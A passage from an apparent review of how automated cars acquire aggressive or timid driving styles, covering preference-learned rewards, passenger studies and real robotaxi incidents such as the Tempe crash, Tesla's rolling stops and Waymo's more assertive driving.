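Muslimani and colleagues describe aggressive driving as involving more collisions, more trips off the track and perhaps more attempts to overtake, and timid driving as keeping a distance from other cars. According to the main text, the preferences followed these indicators. According to the appendix, the experts ranked the races from video alone, without seeing any numbers. Both can be true if the experts knew what to look for. The labels therefore involved human judgment, but the experts seem to have applied a definition that the researchers had already chosen.

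The tests counted the same things. A car that forced its rivals to brake without touching them would add nothing to the collision count, even if people would call it aggressive. The researchers don't report showing the trained cars to people who hadn't seen the definition. The experiment therefore supports the claim that preferences can produce a predefined style, but not that the result matches what people generally mean by aggressive or timid.

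Selection after training also helped. As with Sophy, the researchers chose among policies saved during training, here for how well they showed the intended style. Candidates for the aggressive style had to make at least seven overtaking attempts in a partial test and couldn't be among the slowest quarter. Candidates for the timid style had to be among the 15% with the fewest attempts. The researchers then put both groups through a full test and picked the most extreme policies.

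They applied the same procedure to the default reward, which shows roughly how much selection contributes. With its weights unchanged, the default car had 9.3 collisions when picked for aggression and 4.4 when picked for timidity, so selection alone may have doubled the collisions. It can't explain the difference between 24.1 and 1.0 collisions, most of which presumably comes from the learned weights.

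The timid labels also fitted less well. The aggressive Soft-TAC reward had a coefficient of 0.77, so it matched about 104 of the 118 preferences if there were no ties. The timid reward had a coefficient of about −0.27, and the paper doesn't explain the minus sign. The timid reward matched about 64% of the timid preferences if the researchers measured it against the aggressive ordering, but only 36% if they measured it against the timid ordering. The fit may be poor because the program kept both weights between 0 and 15, so it could stop rewarding overtaking but couldn't penalise it.

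Long recordings are tedious to label, so it is useful to know how much driving an expert needs to see. The researchers recalculated the coefficient on short segments of the races. Segments of 500 steps or more gave nearly the same result as whole races, but shorter ones agreed less well with the experts. At ten steps a second, 500 steps is 50 seconds, far longer than a single overtake.

### Three systems for road driving

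On the road, a style has to work at junctions, in queues and around pedestrians, and most passengers won't rank a hundred drives beforehand. Three systems get the style from different sources. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model choose the reward weights. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the user a slider from −1 to 1. *Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Person2Drive, which adapts a car to one driver at a time.

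| System | What counts as aggressive | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Drive My Way | A higher preferred speed, more weight on keeping to it, and a shorter permitted time to collision | Standard routes in the CARLA simulator, plus ten people who compared the car with recordings of real drivers |
| STAGE | More speed and throttle and, near other vehicles, less distance and more deviation from the lane line | Example scenes and 20 random routes in the MetaDrive simulator |
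| Person2Drive | No single definition, since each driver is a separate style described by ten measurements | Similarity to each of 50 drivers in CARLA, plus a preference study with 50 people |

Drive My Way takes instructions such as "I'm late for work". During training, a language model reads the instruction and a description of the traffic, and proposes settings for the reward

w₁ × safe + w₂ × e^(−α × |speed − preferred speed|) + w₃ × smooth.

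The safe term is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the smooth term works the same way for steering and acceleration. The designers set upper limits for each style in advance, and experts review the settings. Because the speed term is highest at the preferred speed, the reward can encourage driving somewhat faster than normal without encouraging the car to go as fast as possible.

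Wang and colleagues compared the full system with a version whose three weights stayed at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30:

| Measure | Aggressive | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, full system (m/s) | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Distance to the car ahead, full system (m) | 26.4 | 27.6 | 30.1 |
| Successful routes, full system | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| Speed, fixed weights (m/s) | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Distance to the car ahead, fixed weights (m) | 26.5 | 26.6 | 26.9 |

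With fixed weights, the three styles were almost the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the weights need to vary, but they say in that version only the thresholds for time to collision and comfort changed with the style. If so, the preferred speed was fixed too, and that could account for much of the difference.

The ten raters watched recordings of a person driving and of the car using that person's profile, and scored the resemblance from 1 to 10. The averages for four drivers ranged from 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. The system hadn't trained on recordings of two of the four drivers. The scores are good evidence that the car can drive like a particular person, but the raters didn't judge whether it seemed aggressive when someone asked it to be.

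STAGE learns from pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, but a scoring rule makes the comparisons instead of a person. The resulting style value is an input to a program that imitates recorded human driving, not a reward that the car tries to maximise. A higher value makes the program copy the more aggressive examples. This avoids the runaway effect of the racing experiment, because the program isn't rewarded for driving more aggressively than the people it copies. But the recordings have to contain every style a user might want, so Liu and colleagues asked their drivers to vary their behaviour on purpose.

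In the example scenes, a higher style value made the car plan a faster left turn across oncoming traffic, and overtake where a lower value made it wait. On the random routes, STAGE safely covered 92% of the distance on average, compared with 79% for a version of an earlier method with three fixed styles. To test how well the car reproduced a human style, Liu and colleagues measured the style value of a human drive, fed it to the car and measured the style value of the car's drive. They used STAGE's own scoring rule for both measurements, so a fault in the rule wouldn't show up.

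Liu and colleagues acknowledge that under their rule the same value may mean flooring the accelerator in one place and making a slow turn in another, so a user might have to keep moving the slider. This is to be expected of a score based on raw speed and throttle. The rule also counts other vehicles only within 20 metres, so, like Sony's distance margins, it leaves out the oncoming car at the left turn. At first, it would give a driver who cuts across that car the same score as one who turns onto an empty road at the same speed.

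Person2Drive describes a driving style with ten measurements instead of labels such as "aggressive". Dong and colleagues had 50 people drive four one-kilometre routes with a steering wheel and pedals, two routes eight times each and the other two twice each. From a longer list, they chose the ten measurements that varied most between drivers, and scaled them separately for each route because a speed that is aggressive in town may be cautious on a motorway. They then trained a network to predict the ten values from a path, and adjusted the last part of a driving program until its paths had the desired values.

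They measure similarity on a scale where 1 means that two sets of drives are statistically identical. Drives by the same person averaged 0.94 and drives by different people 0.68, so the ten numbers can be used to tell drivers apart. But adapting the car to a driver raised its similarity to that driver only from 0.665 to 0.680. By this measure, the personalised car was about as similar to its driver as another person was. In a separate comparison, the researchers' method scored 0.71, compared with 0.68 for direct imitation and preference learning and 0.66 for inverse reinforcement learning.

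People noticed the small improvement. In the preference study, they chose the personalised car over the original 76% of the time on one route and 72% on another. The personalised car still completed 98% of its routes, so personalisation didn't noticeably make it less capable.

Dong and colleagues also tried their method on a dataset that does label drivers as aggressive, normal or conservative. Training on the aggressive drives raised the car's similarity to aggressive drivers from 0.845 to 0.861. Its similarity to normal drivers fell from 0.944 to 0.931, so it still drove more like a normal driver than an aggressive one.

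## What passengers and drivers say they want

Learning a reward from someone's driving makes sense only if that person wants a car to drive the way they do. Kuderer and colleagues assumed this in 2015. Psychologists and car makers have since tested this assumption by driving people around in different styles and asking what they thought.

### More than one scale

Researchers usually measure a person's driving style by asking them about it. Most of this research uses the questionnaire that Taubman-Ben-Ari, Mikulincer and Gillath (2004) developed in *The multidimensional driving style inventory*. They looked for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike and found eight: dissociative (easily distracted), anxious, risky, angry, high-velocity, distress reduction (doing relaxing things at the wheel), patient, and careful.

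A single scale from timid to aggressive merges styles that the inventory separates. An angry driver may keep to the speed limit and honk at everyone who hesitates, while a high-velocity driver may be polite. At the other end, a careful driver waits for a six-second gap and takes it, but an anxious driver may let that gap go, then worry about the queue behind and take a worse one. If a reward has only one control for boldness, turning it down could produce either the careful driver or the anxious one.

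The list of styles also depends on where researchers ask. *The Romanian version of the multidimensional driving style inventory* found an additional style, in which drivers break rules that seem irrational in the circumstances. Someone who drives through a red light at an empty junction for that reason may not feel aggressive.

People seem to have some idea of how they drive. *Couple similarity for driving style* found that, among 413 couples, people's descriptions of their own driving correlated with their partners' descriptions of it. But people find it harder to recognise their own driving from the passenger seat.

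### The style people think is theirs

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the car repeated four of the tasks in four styles: their own, another student's, a defensive one and an aggressive one. None of them knew that one of the styles was their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings because people in a pilot test had recognised their own struggles with the simulator's controls.

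On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. Yet most believed they were choosing their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they rated as most like theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their actual style. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

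Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. But people may also decide that a ride resembles their own driving because they enjoyed it. The students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The p-value also makes the result look stronger than it is, because the test treats about 60 choices by 15 people as independent. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the others, several students had left more room than the defensive car did but still preferred it. One said of a recording of their own driving, "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

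One of the two significant tasks included a left turn at a traffic light. The researchers scored how defensive the turn was by how early the car braked and how fast it approached and turned, but not by the size of the gap in traffic it accepted. The students may have wanted a gentler turn without wanting a longer wait.

### Replays, sliders and a real motorway

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a much more realistic simulator, with a full car cabin on a moving platform. Of 42 people, ten dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 rode along a winding rural road in four styles, in clear weather and in rain. The passive and sporty styles used settings from the 15th and 85th percentiles of real drivers, a third style kept to the centre of the lane, and the fourth replayed the passenger's own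 driving. These are the average ratings out of 10:

| Style | Satisfaction | Comfort | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Lane centre | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Own driving | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Sporty | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

Only 18% of the passengers clearly recognised their own driving.

Both experiments may have recorded people's "own" style as more aggressive than it is on the road. Haselberger and colleagues acknowledge that some people drive more aggressively in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. If that happened here, passengers who preferred a calmer style than their recorded one may have been choosing the way they normally drive. Basu and colleagues' students mostly rated the simulator as fairly similar to their daily driving, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

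In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) let 14 people adjust a simulated car on a motorway until they liked how it drove. The car they settled on drove more slowly and smoothly than they did, stayed closer to the lane centre and kept larger distances. Some of this difference may come from the software, since a computer usually steers more steadily than a person whatever the settings.

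Shah and colleagues also report that people's preferences were often the inverse of their own driving, which may overstate how much the two differ. Suppose two people drive at 130 and 120 km/h and set the car to 110 and 100. The faster driver still wants the faster car. But both drive above the overall average of 115 and set the car below it, so their preferences look inverted when speeds are measured from that average. Whether this happened depends on how the researchers standardised their measurements.

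Other studies find that people are more comfortable when an automated car drives as they do. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025) had people drive 24 varied sections of British road in a moving simulator and ride through them in three automated styles. Passengers were more comfortable when the car's speed, jerk, lane position and turning motion were closer to their own. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) took 42 Mercedes-Benz employees onto a German motorway in an automated car that drove defensively. Defensive and moderate drivers found the car more comfortable than aggressive drivers did, though the groups thought it equally safe.

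These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that boldness runs from 0 to 10 and that

comfort = 10 − car's boldness − ½ × difference from the passenger's own boldness.

A bold driver, rated 8 for boldness, gives a careful car rated 2 a score of 5 and a bold car rated 8 a score of 2. A careful driver rated 3 gives the same two cars 7.5 and −0.5. Both drivers prefer the careful car, but each car gets a higher score from the driver whose style is closer to its own. *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust* found a similar pattern. Careful and aggressive drivers both trusted careful cars more than aggressive ones, but aggressive drivers trusted aggressive cars more than careful drivers did.

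The formula is incomplete, because it gives every passenger the most comfort at a boldness of 0, where the car might never leave the kerb. Passengers don't want that either. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles under Distinct Driving Styles* reports that aggressive and hesitant driving both produce distrust, with different patterns of brain activity and attention.

### Passengers with somewhere to go

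Paying customers are less patient than people in a simulator, who won't be late for anything if the car waits a long time at a junction. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 29, who had used driverless taxis. Many complained that the cars were too cautious. One remembered a car that kept letting others go and stood still for more than half an hour.

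One rider liked that a robotaxi stays calm when someone cuts in, unlike human drivers who start competing, but he also complained that it is too timid to compete for a lane and said that nobody in a hurry would choose it. Both opinions are reasonable, but if he compared two recorded drives, his choice would reflect only the one that mattered to him that day.

Cautious driving wasn't always comfortable, either. A passenger in Wuhan said the car kept braking hard because other drivers cut in front of it. The simulated rural road had only four oncoming trucks, and they followed a script, so they couldn't take advantage of a timid car.

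The situation changes preferences in smaller ways too. In Haselberger and colleagues' experiment, comfort in the sporty style fell from 6.3 in clear weather to 5.3 in rain. Oncoming trucks made passengers less relaxed in every style except the passive one, in which the car moved about 20 centimetres away from the trucks. Only 15% of the passengers clearly noticed differences in how the cars reacted to oncoming traffic, so an interviewer who asked what they wanted would probably not have heard about the extra distance.

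Passengers' personalities only weakly predicted their ratings. The strongest correlation that Haselberger and colleagues found between a passenger's score on the driving style inventory and any rating was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. People with high scores for anger tended to be less comfortable whichever style the car used. A designer therefore couldn't reliably choose a style for new passengers from their answers to the questionnaire.

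Preferences may also change with experience. Vasile and colleagues found that trust rose after a ride, regardless of how closely the car's style matched the passenger's. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people who come to trust the technology may accept bolder driving, but a two-hour experiment can't test that.

### The same manoeuvre from outside

All of these studies questioned people inside the car. A reward based on their ratings reflects the interests of oncoming drivers or those queued behind only if the passenger cares about them.

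Sometimes a manoeuvre that makes the passenger more comfortable is worse for someone else. When the passive car moves away from an oncoming truck, it also moves towards the edge of the road, where a pedestrian or cyclist would lose the 20 centimetres that the passenger gained. Pedestrians also need to know what a car will do. One robotaxi rider told Deng and He that a human driver can sense whether someone wants to cross, but the robotaxi only registers that somebody is there.

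Other drivers also adapt to a car's driving style. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested a simulated car designed to make human drivers slow down. It worked at first, but over repeated encounters people learned to pass the car or avoid its manoeuvres. An assertive style that works at first may therefore stop working once local drivers know it. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, a meta-analysis, describes earlier findings on whether human drivers cooperate with automated cars as inconsistent.

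### Demonstrations and ratings as training data

If people want an automated car to drive more calmly than they do, recordings of their own driving are the wrong examples to learn from. Vasile and colleagues instead asked people to drive normally for half the route, and then to drive the way they would want an automated car to drive. This method doesn't assume that the two styles are the same, but the person at the wheel, unlike a passenger, still has control and can see each manoeuvre coming. Basu and colleagues doubt that people can always demonstrate the style they want.

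Corrections made during a ride are closer to what is needed, because the person is reacting to the car in a particular place. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues tested this in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), with 43 regular users of driver assistance in a moving simulator. The car controlled its own speed, and drivers could override it with the pedals or change its set speed. After each drive, the adaptive version adjusted its speed at the places where the driver had intervened. For example, if the car had planned 80 km/h and the driver pressed the pedal to reach 90, its planned speed there on the next drive would be about 85.

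Average satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5, and 40 of the 43 drivers preferred the adapted speeds. The share of driving time with a correction active fell from 55% to 23%. It might have fallen further with more practice, but each person had only two drives to correct the adaptive version. Everyone also tried the ordinary version first, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to the simulator.

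The car learned accidental corrections as well as deliberate ones, and drivers found the accidental ones irritating to undo. Some drivers preferred the adaptive version's speeds but rated it lower overall because it gave no explanation for driving above or below the displayed speed. A reward trained on their overall ratings would penalize the driving for a fault in the display.

A reward fitted to many people's ratings can also fail the minority. Suppose 70% of passengers prefer to wait at a certain gap and 30% prefer to go. A reward fitted to their pairwise preferences scores waiting about 0.85 higher than going, so a car that maximises it always waits. The 30% never get the ride they prefer, even though the reward reflects the split exactly. To serve both groups, the policy needs information about who is in the car.

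Designers can't set the collision penalty from any kind of passenger feedback, because passengers can't feel the difference between a gap with a one-in-a-million risk of a crash and one with a tenth of that risk. Passengers can judge harsh braking, tedious waits and how close a truck seemed, but designers have to get the crash risk from another source.

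## Driving styles in cars on public roads

Crash records from public roads can supply risk figures that passengers can't. They explain much less about driving style, because the companies that run the cars don't publish their reward functions or the cost functions that their planning software minimises. When a robotaxi takes a small gap, an outsider can't tell whether the cause was a low weight on collisions, a hand-written rule or a wrong prediction about the other driver. The style may not come from a learned reward at all. Outsiders have to rely on documents from regulators and crash investigators, a few company statements and a lot of bystander video.

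### The one-second delay in Tempe

The most detailed of these documents is about a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, running the company's own driving software with a human operator at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

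| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 72 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 72 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 70 | Detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Recognised a bicycle in its path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 65 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
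| 0 | 63 | Hit her |

The software spent most of the time trying to classify the woman. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted that she would stay where she was or continue along the next lane, so it detected no conflict for four seconds. No collision penalty would have fixed this, because the software's estimate of the risk was wrong.

Uber chose the delay to keep the ride smooth. Its software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. Streetsblog (2018) cited the journalist Timothy Lee's explanation that more cautious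 software slams on the brakes unnecessarily more often, which makes the ride safer but less comfortable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 alarms in 1,000 are false and that a one-second check identifies nearly all the false ones. The check is worthwhile if a second's delay in the one real emergency does less harm than 999 needless hard stops, some of which could cause rear-end collisions. But at 70 km/h a car covers 19 metres in that second, so the delay could easily kill someone. Uber relied on the operator to prevent this. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, though, and the operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up only about a second before the impact.

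Removing the delay would not have been enough to save Herzberg, because Uber also limited how the car could brake afterwards. The car could brake at up to 7 m/s², with jerk still limited to 5 m/s³, and only if that would avoid the crash altogether. Otherwise it slowed gently. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but at that jerk limit a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

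By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 50 to 55 km/h if it had started braking immediately but kept to the jerk limit. Going straight to 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. The police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, and it was about 22 metres away. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so it might still have hit her, but slowly. A jerk limit that seems harmless as a comfort setting can therefore make a crash worse when the car has only a second to brake.

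After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept a record of each object's earlier positions and braked as hard as allowed even when braking could only soften a collision. The NTSB also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its decision to remove the second operator from each car, so the death had several causes.

Braking unnecessarily is also a fault, but it may be a less dangerous one. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the US road safety regulator closed its inquiry because it found little demonstrated hazard. This weakens the safety case for suppressing false alarms, but only somewhat, because a Tesla driver can press the accelerator to cancel a needless slowdown, and those slowdowns may have been much milder than the emergency stops that worried Uber.

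### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla lets customers choose a driving style by name. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it. An early version had an "Assertive" profile. CarExpert reported that this profile kept a smaller gap to the car in front, changed lanes more often and could roll through stop signs. The Drive reported that the "Average" profile also allowed rolling stops.

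Tesla described the feature in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the road safety regulator. The car rolled through at up to 9 km/h only if all of these conditions held:

- The driver had enabled the feature.
- Every road into the junction had a stop sign.
- The car was already travelling below 9 km/h.
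- It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- It could see well enough on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less.

This is a rare public specification of a driving style, and it consists of conditions instead of weights. But a reward that trades progress against safety could easily produce the same behaviour. Stopping from 9 km/h and setting off again takes a little over a second longer than rolling through. With a penalty of 1 for each second and 10 million for a collision, the best policy is to roll through if that adds less than about a 1-in-8-million chance of a crash. The added risk is probably below that threshold at an empty junction with good visibility.

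The law requires a full stop at a stop sign whether or not anyone is coming, so the rule works like a hard limit that can't be traded against other goals. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, then agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable, through a software update, the feature that let them roll through stop signs. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Many human drivers roll through stop signs, and a car that learned from them would probably do the same, but under the recall this common habit counted as a safety defect.

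### Mad Max and the federal inquiries

Tesla later offered profiles that differ mainly in speed. On 16 October 2025 it released one called "Mad Max" and promoted it on social media as suitable for drivers who were running late, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes Tesla as saying that the profile has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the one called "Hurry". Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that Tesla had already tried a Mad Max mode in 2018 and withdrawn it after public criticism.

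Drivers reported that cars in Tesla's Mad Max mode exceeded the speed limit. Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters that NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said the human at the wheel was fully responsible for how the car drove. Under that view, a driver who selects Mad Max is as responsible for the car's speeding as one who presses the accelerator, even though they haven't chosen each manoeuvre and may not anticipate the next one.

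A week before the release, NHTSA had opened a wider inquiry covering about 2.9 million cars. In its opening notice, NHTSA (2025) counted 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD engaged, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most involved running red lights or entering an oncoming lane. Some cars stopped at a red light and then drove on before it changed. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made a correction.

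These reports may have nothing to do with an aggressive driving style. A car that drives through a red light because it misread the signal has made a perception error, which a more cautious profile might not prevent. In December, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a request for data that included whether each car had perceived the signals correctly. The 33 details requested for every incident do not include the driver's chosen speed profile. The request's definition of the alleged defect covers signals, lane use and railway crossings, but not speeding. Unless Tesla's logs show which profile was in use, the inquiry is unlikely to establish whether cars break the law more often in bolder profiles.

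The inquiry appears to be still open in December 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* that Tesla received extra time to review more than 8,000 possible violations. In March, Electrek listed two other federal inquiries into FSD, one about how it handles poor visibility and one about how Tesla reports crashes. NHTSA had just upgraded the visibility inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage.

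Tesla's robotaxis make it harder to hold a driver responsible. Its Cybercab, which began commercial service in Austin, Texas, in September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals. On 9 October, NHTSA (2026) began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The evidence so far is thin, with one complaint, three videos and no crashes. But if a robotaxi does speed past a school, nobody in the car chose that speed or could have reduced it, so the company is more clearly responsible.

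Tesla's overall crash record doesn't show whether its driving styles are safe either. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter accusing the company of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. Hill and Parkinson (2026) noted in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal crash records are heavily redacted. A record that the software was engaged doesn't establish that the software caused the crash, let alone what part its driving style played.

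### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo sets the driving style of its driverless taxis for all passengers instead of letting them choose from a list of named styles. It bases that style partly on rider feedback. Waymo (2022) described using feedback from hundreds of riders to make braking smoother at San Francisco's many four-way stops.

For years, Waymo's cars had a reputation for excessive politeness. In June 2025, SFist (2025) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that the cars had begun to creep forward at crossings when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as impatient human drivers do. That December, in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive".

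Ludwick said that a car that is too passive disrupts the traffic around it, and that Waymo couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without changing how its cars drove. His example was a delivery truck that stops and blocks the lane. A car behind the truck can't obey both the law against crossing a double yellow line and the law against obstructing traffic. A human driver would cross the line and go around, and Waymo's cars now do the same. In a ranked list of rules, the rule against obstruction would have to go above the rule against crossing the line, at least when the way is clear.

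People reacted differently depending on whether they were inside or outside the car. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough, and once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She now takes them there happily, even though some of the gaps seem very tight from the back seat. Marc Schreiber was on foot when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it, and he preferred the old driving style.

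Some of the new behaviour looked unlawful. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they couldn't ticket a car without a driver. A new state law was about to close that gap. One person told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo roll through a stop, although the company says it designs its cars to stop fully. More seriously, schools in Austin had counted 19 times when Waymos illegally passed a stopped school bus, and NHTSA had opened an inquiry, according to MotorBiscuit. Waymo planned a voluntary software recall, according to a headline in EVMagz.

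Nothing public establishes a link between the school bus cases and the delivery truck case. A car that has become readier to go around stopped vehicles could go around some it should wait behind, but the cars might equally have failed to recognise the bus's signals, which would be a fault in perception.

### Injuries and blocked roads

The crash statistics show no sign that the change made Waymo's cars more dangerous overall. Bindley writes that in late 2025 Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes than human drivers in which someone was seriously injured or killed, and a spokeswoman said its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver. By November 2026, the company was reporting 95% fewer serious-injury crashes over 271 million miles (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*).

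If the first figure covers exactly 100 million miles and Waymo used the same method both times, the company had about 97% fewer such crashes than human drivers over the next 171 million miles. That doesn't show that assertiveness is harmless, because Waymo also changed much else in its software and moved into new cities over the same period. The style could have raised the risk while other improvements lowered it by more. Serious-injury crashes are also too rare and too severe to reflect much of what people mean by style. The statistics leave out effects such as Schreiber's fright or an oncoming driver having to brake.

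The harm from excessive caution is easiest to see when cars stop. Fortune (2023) quotes a post about six Cruise robotaxis that stood at a San Francisco junction for 20 minutes and stopped traffic. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos and eventually called the police.

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, as Waymo and emergency officials confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). The ambulance had to take another route, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that this did not significantly hinder the response. In another emergency, the same delay could be fatal, and a count of the car's own collisions would not include that death.

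These cases support the argument for assertiveness less directly than they seem to. A car that stays stopped at a green light for most of an hour has probably failed to interpret the situation, or lost contact with whoever could help it, rather than judged gaps in traffic too cautiously. A lower collision penalty might not get it moving. Blocked roads show that stopping can cause harm, but only some stops result from a timid driving style.

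Hesitant cars may also get hit from behind. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes under computer control between September 2016 and March 2018, and were the striking vehicle in only two. The software may have driven too timidly for the people around it, but ordinary bad luck in traffic could also explain the pattern. Without a count of how often human-driven cars get hit on the same roads, there is no way to tell how many of the crashes hesitation caused.

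A better argument for assertiveness is that timid robotaxis can lose riders to more dangerous human-driven cars. Jeffries avoided Waymos downtown before the change, and if she took a human-driven taxi instead, it was the more dangerous choice by Waymo's own figures. Suppose that robotaxis carry 50 of a city's 100 daily trips, at a twentieth of the human risk. If the risk of one human-driven trip is 1, the total is 50 × 0.05 + 50 = 52.5. If a bolder style doubles the robotaxis' risk but raises their share to 60 trips, the city's total risk falls to 60 × 0.1 + 40 = 46.

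The benefit may disappear if the extra passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. The calculation leaves out who bears the risk. A car that starts moving sooner at a crossing adds risk for pedestrians, who don't get a quicker ride. It also doesn't justify every kind of bold driving. Going around a delivery truck saves several minutes, while passing a school bus saves perhaps half a minute and puts children in danger.

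### Robotaxis face to face

Robotaxis have mostly encountered human drivers, but that is changing in cities where several companies operate. In October 2026, bystanders in Austin filmed a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a vehicle from Amazon's Zoox stuck on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The fullest account, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relies on the person who filmed the scene. In that account, the Waymo kept edging forward and the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its way, but after they had moved back and forth repeatedly, none of them had got through.

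In the blog post *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) suggests that companies trained their cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. This is plausible, given how badly some simulated policies did in unfamiliar traffic, but none of the three companies has published an explanation that would confirm it.

The Austin case also doesn't quite match the game of chicken, in which problems arise when both cars push or both yield. Here, by the bystander's account, one car pushed and another yielded, which should have resolved the conflict between them. Perhaps the Zoox left no room, or the Cybercab treated each pause by the Waymo as a signal to move forward again. A human driver would probably have waved or pointed at a gap between the parked cars.

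A second stand-off happened early in November. Chase Dowling, who was riding in a Cybercab in Austin, posted on X that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with his car. Another Waymo had pulled up behind, so the Cybercab could not move forward or back. Dowling's photographs, which Alvarez reproduces, support his account of where the cars were. However considerately the Cybercab drove, it could not end the stand-off, because the first Waymo needed to reverse.

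Both stories involve cars running different companies' software, and 凤凰网 blames the deadlock on algorithms that can't negotiate with each other. But cars from a single company get stuck too. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*, a local television report, describes three Waymos that blocked a dead-end street on 6 December 2025. Two appeared to have touched, and the third had stopped facing them. A Waymo employee had to come to the scene. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* reports another case from 2026.

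Identical software can even make coordination worse. Suppose two cars meet, both stop, and each waits three seconds before going if the other is still stationary. They will set off together, stop together and repeat this indefinitely. If each instead waits a random time between one and five seconds, and needs half a second to notice that the other has moved, both will set off on about 23% of attempts. The chance of this happening three times in a row is about 1%. Human drivers naturally vary in how long they hesitate.

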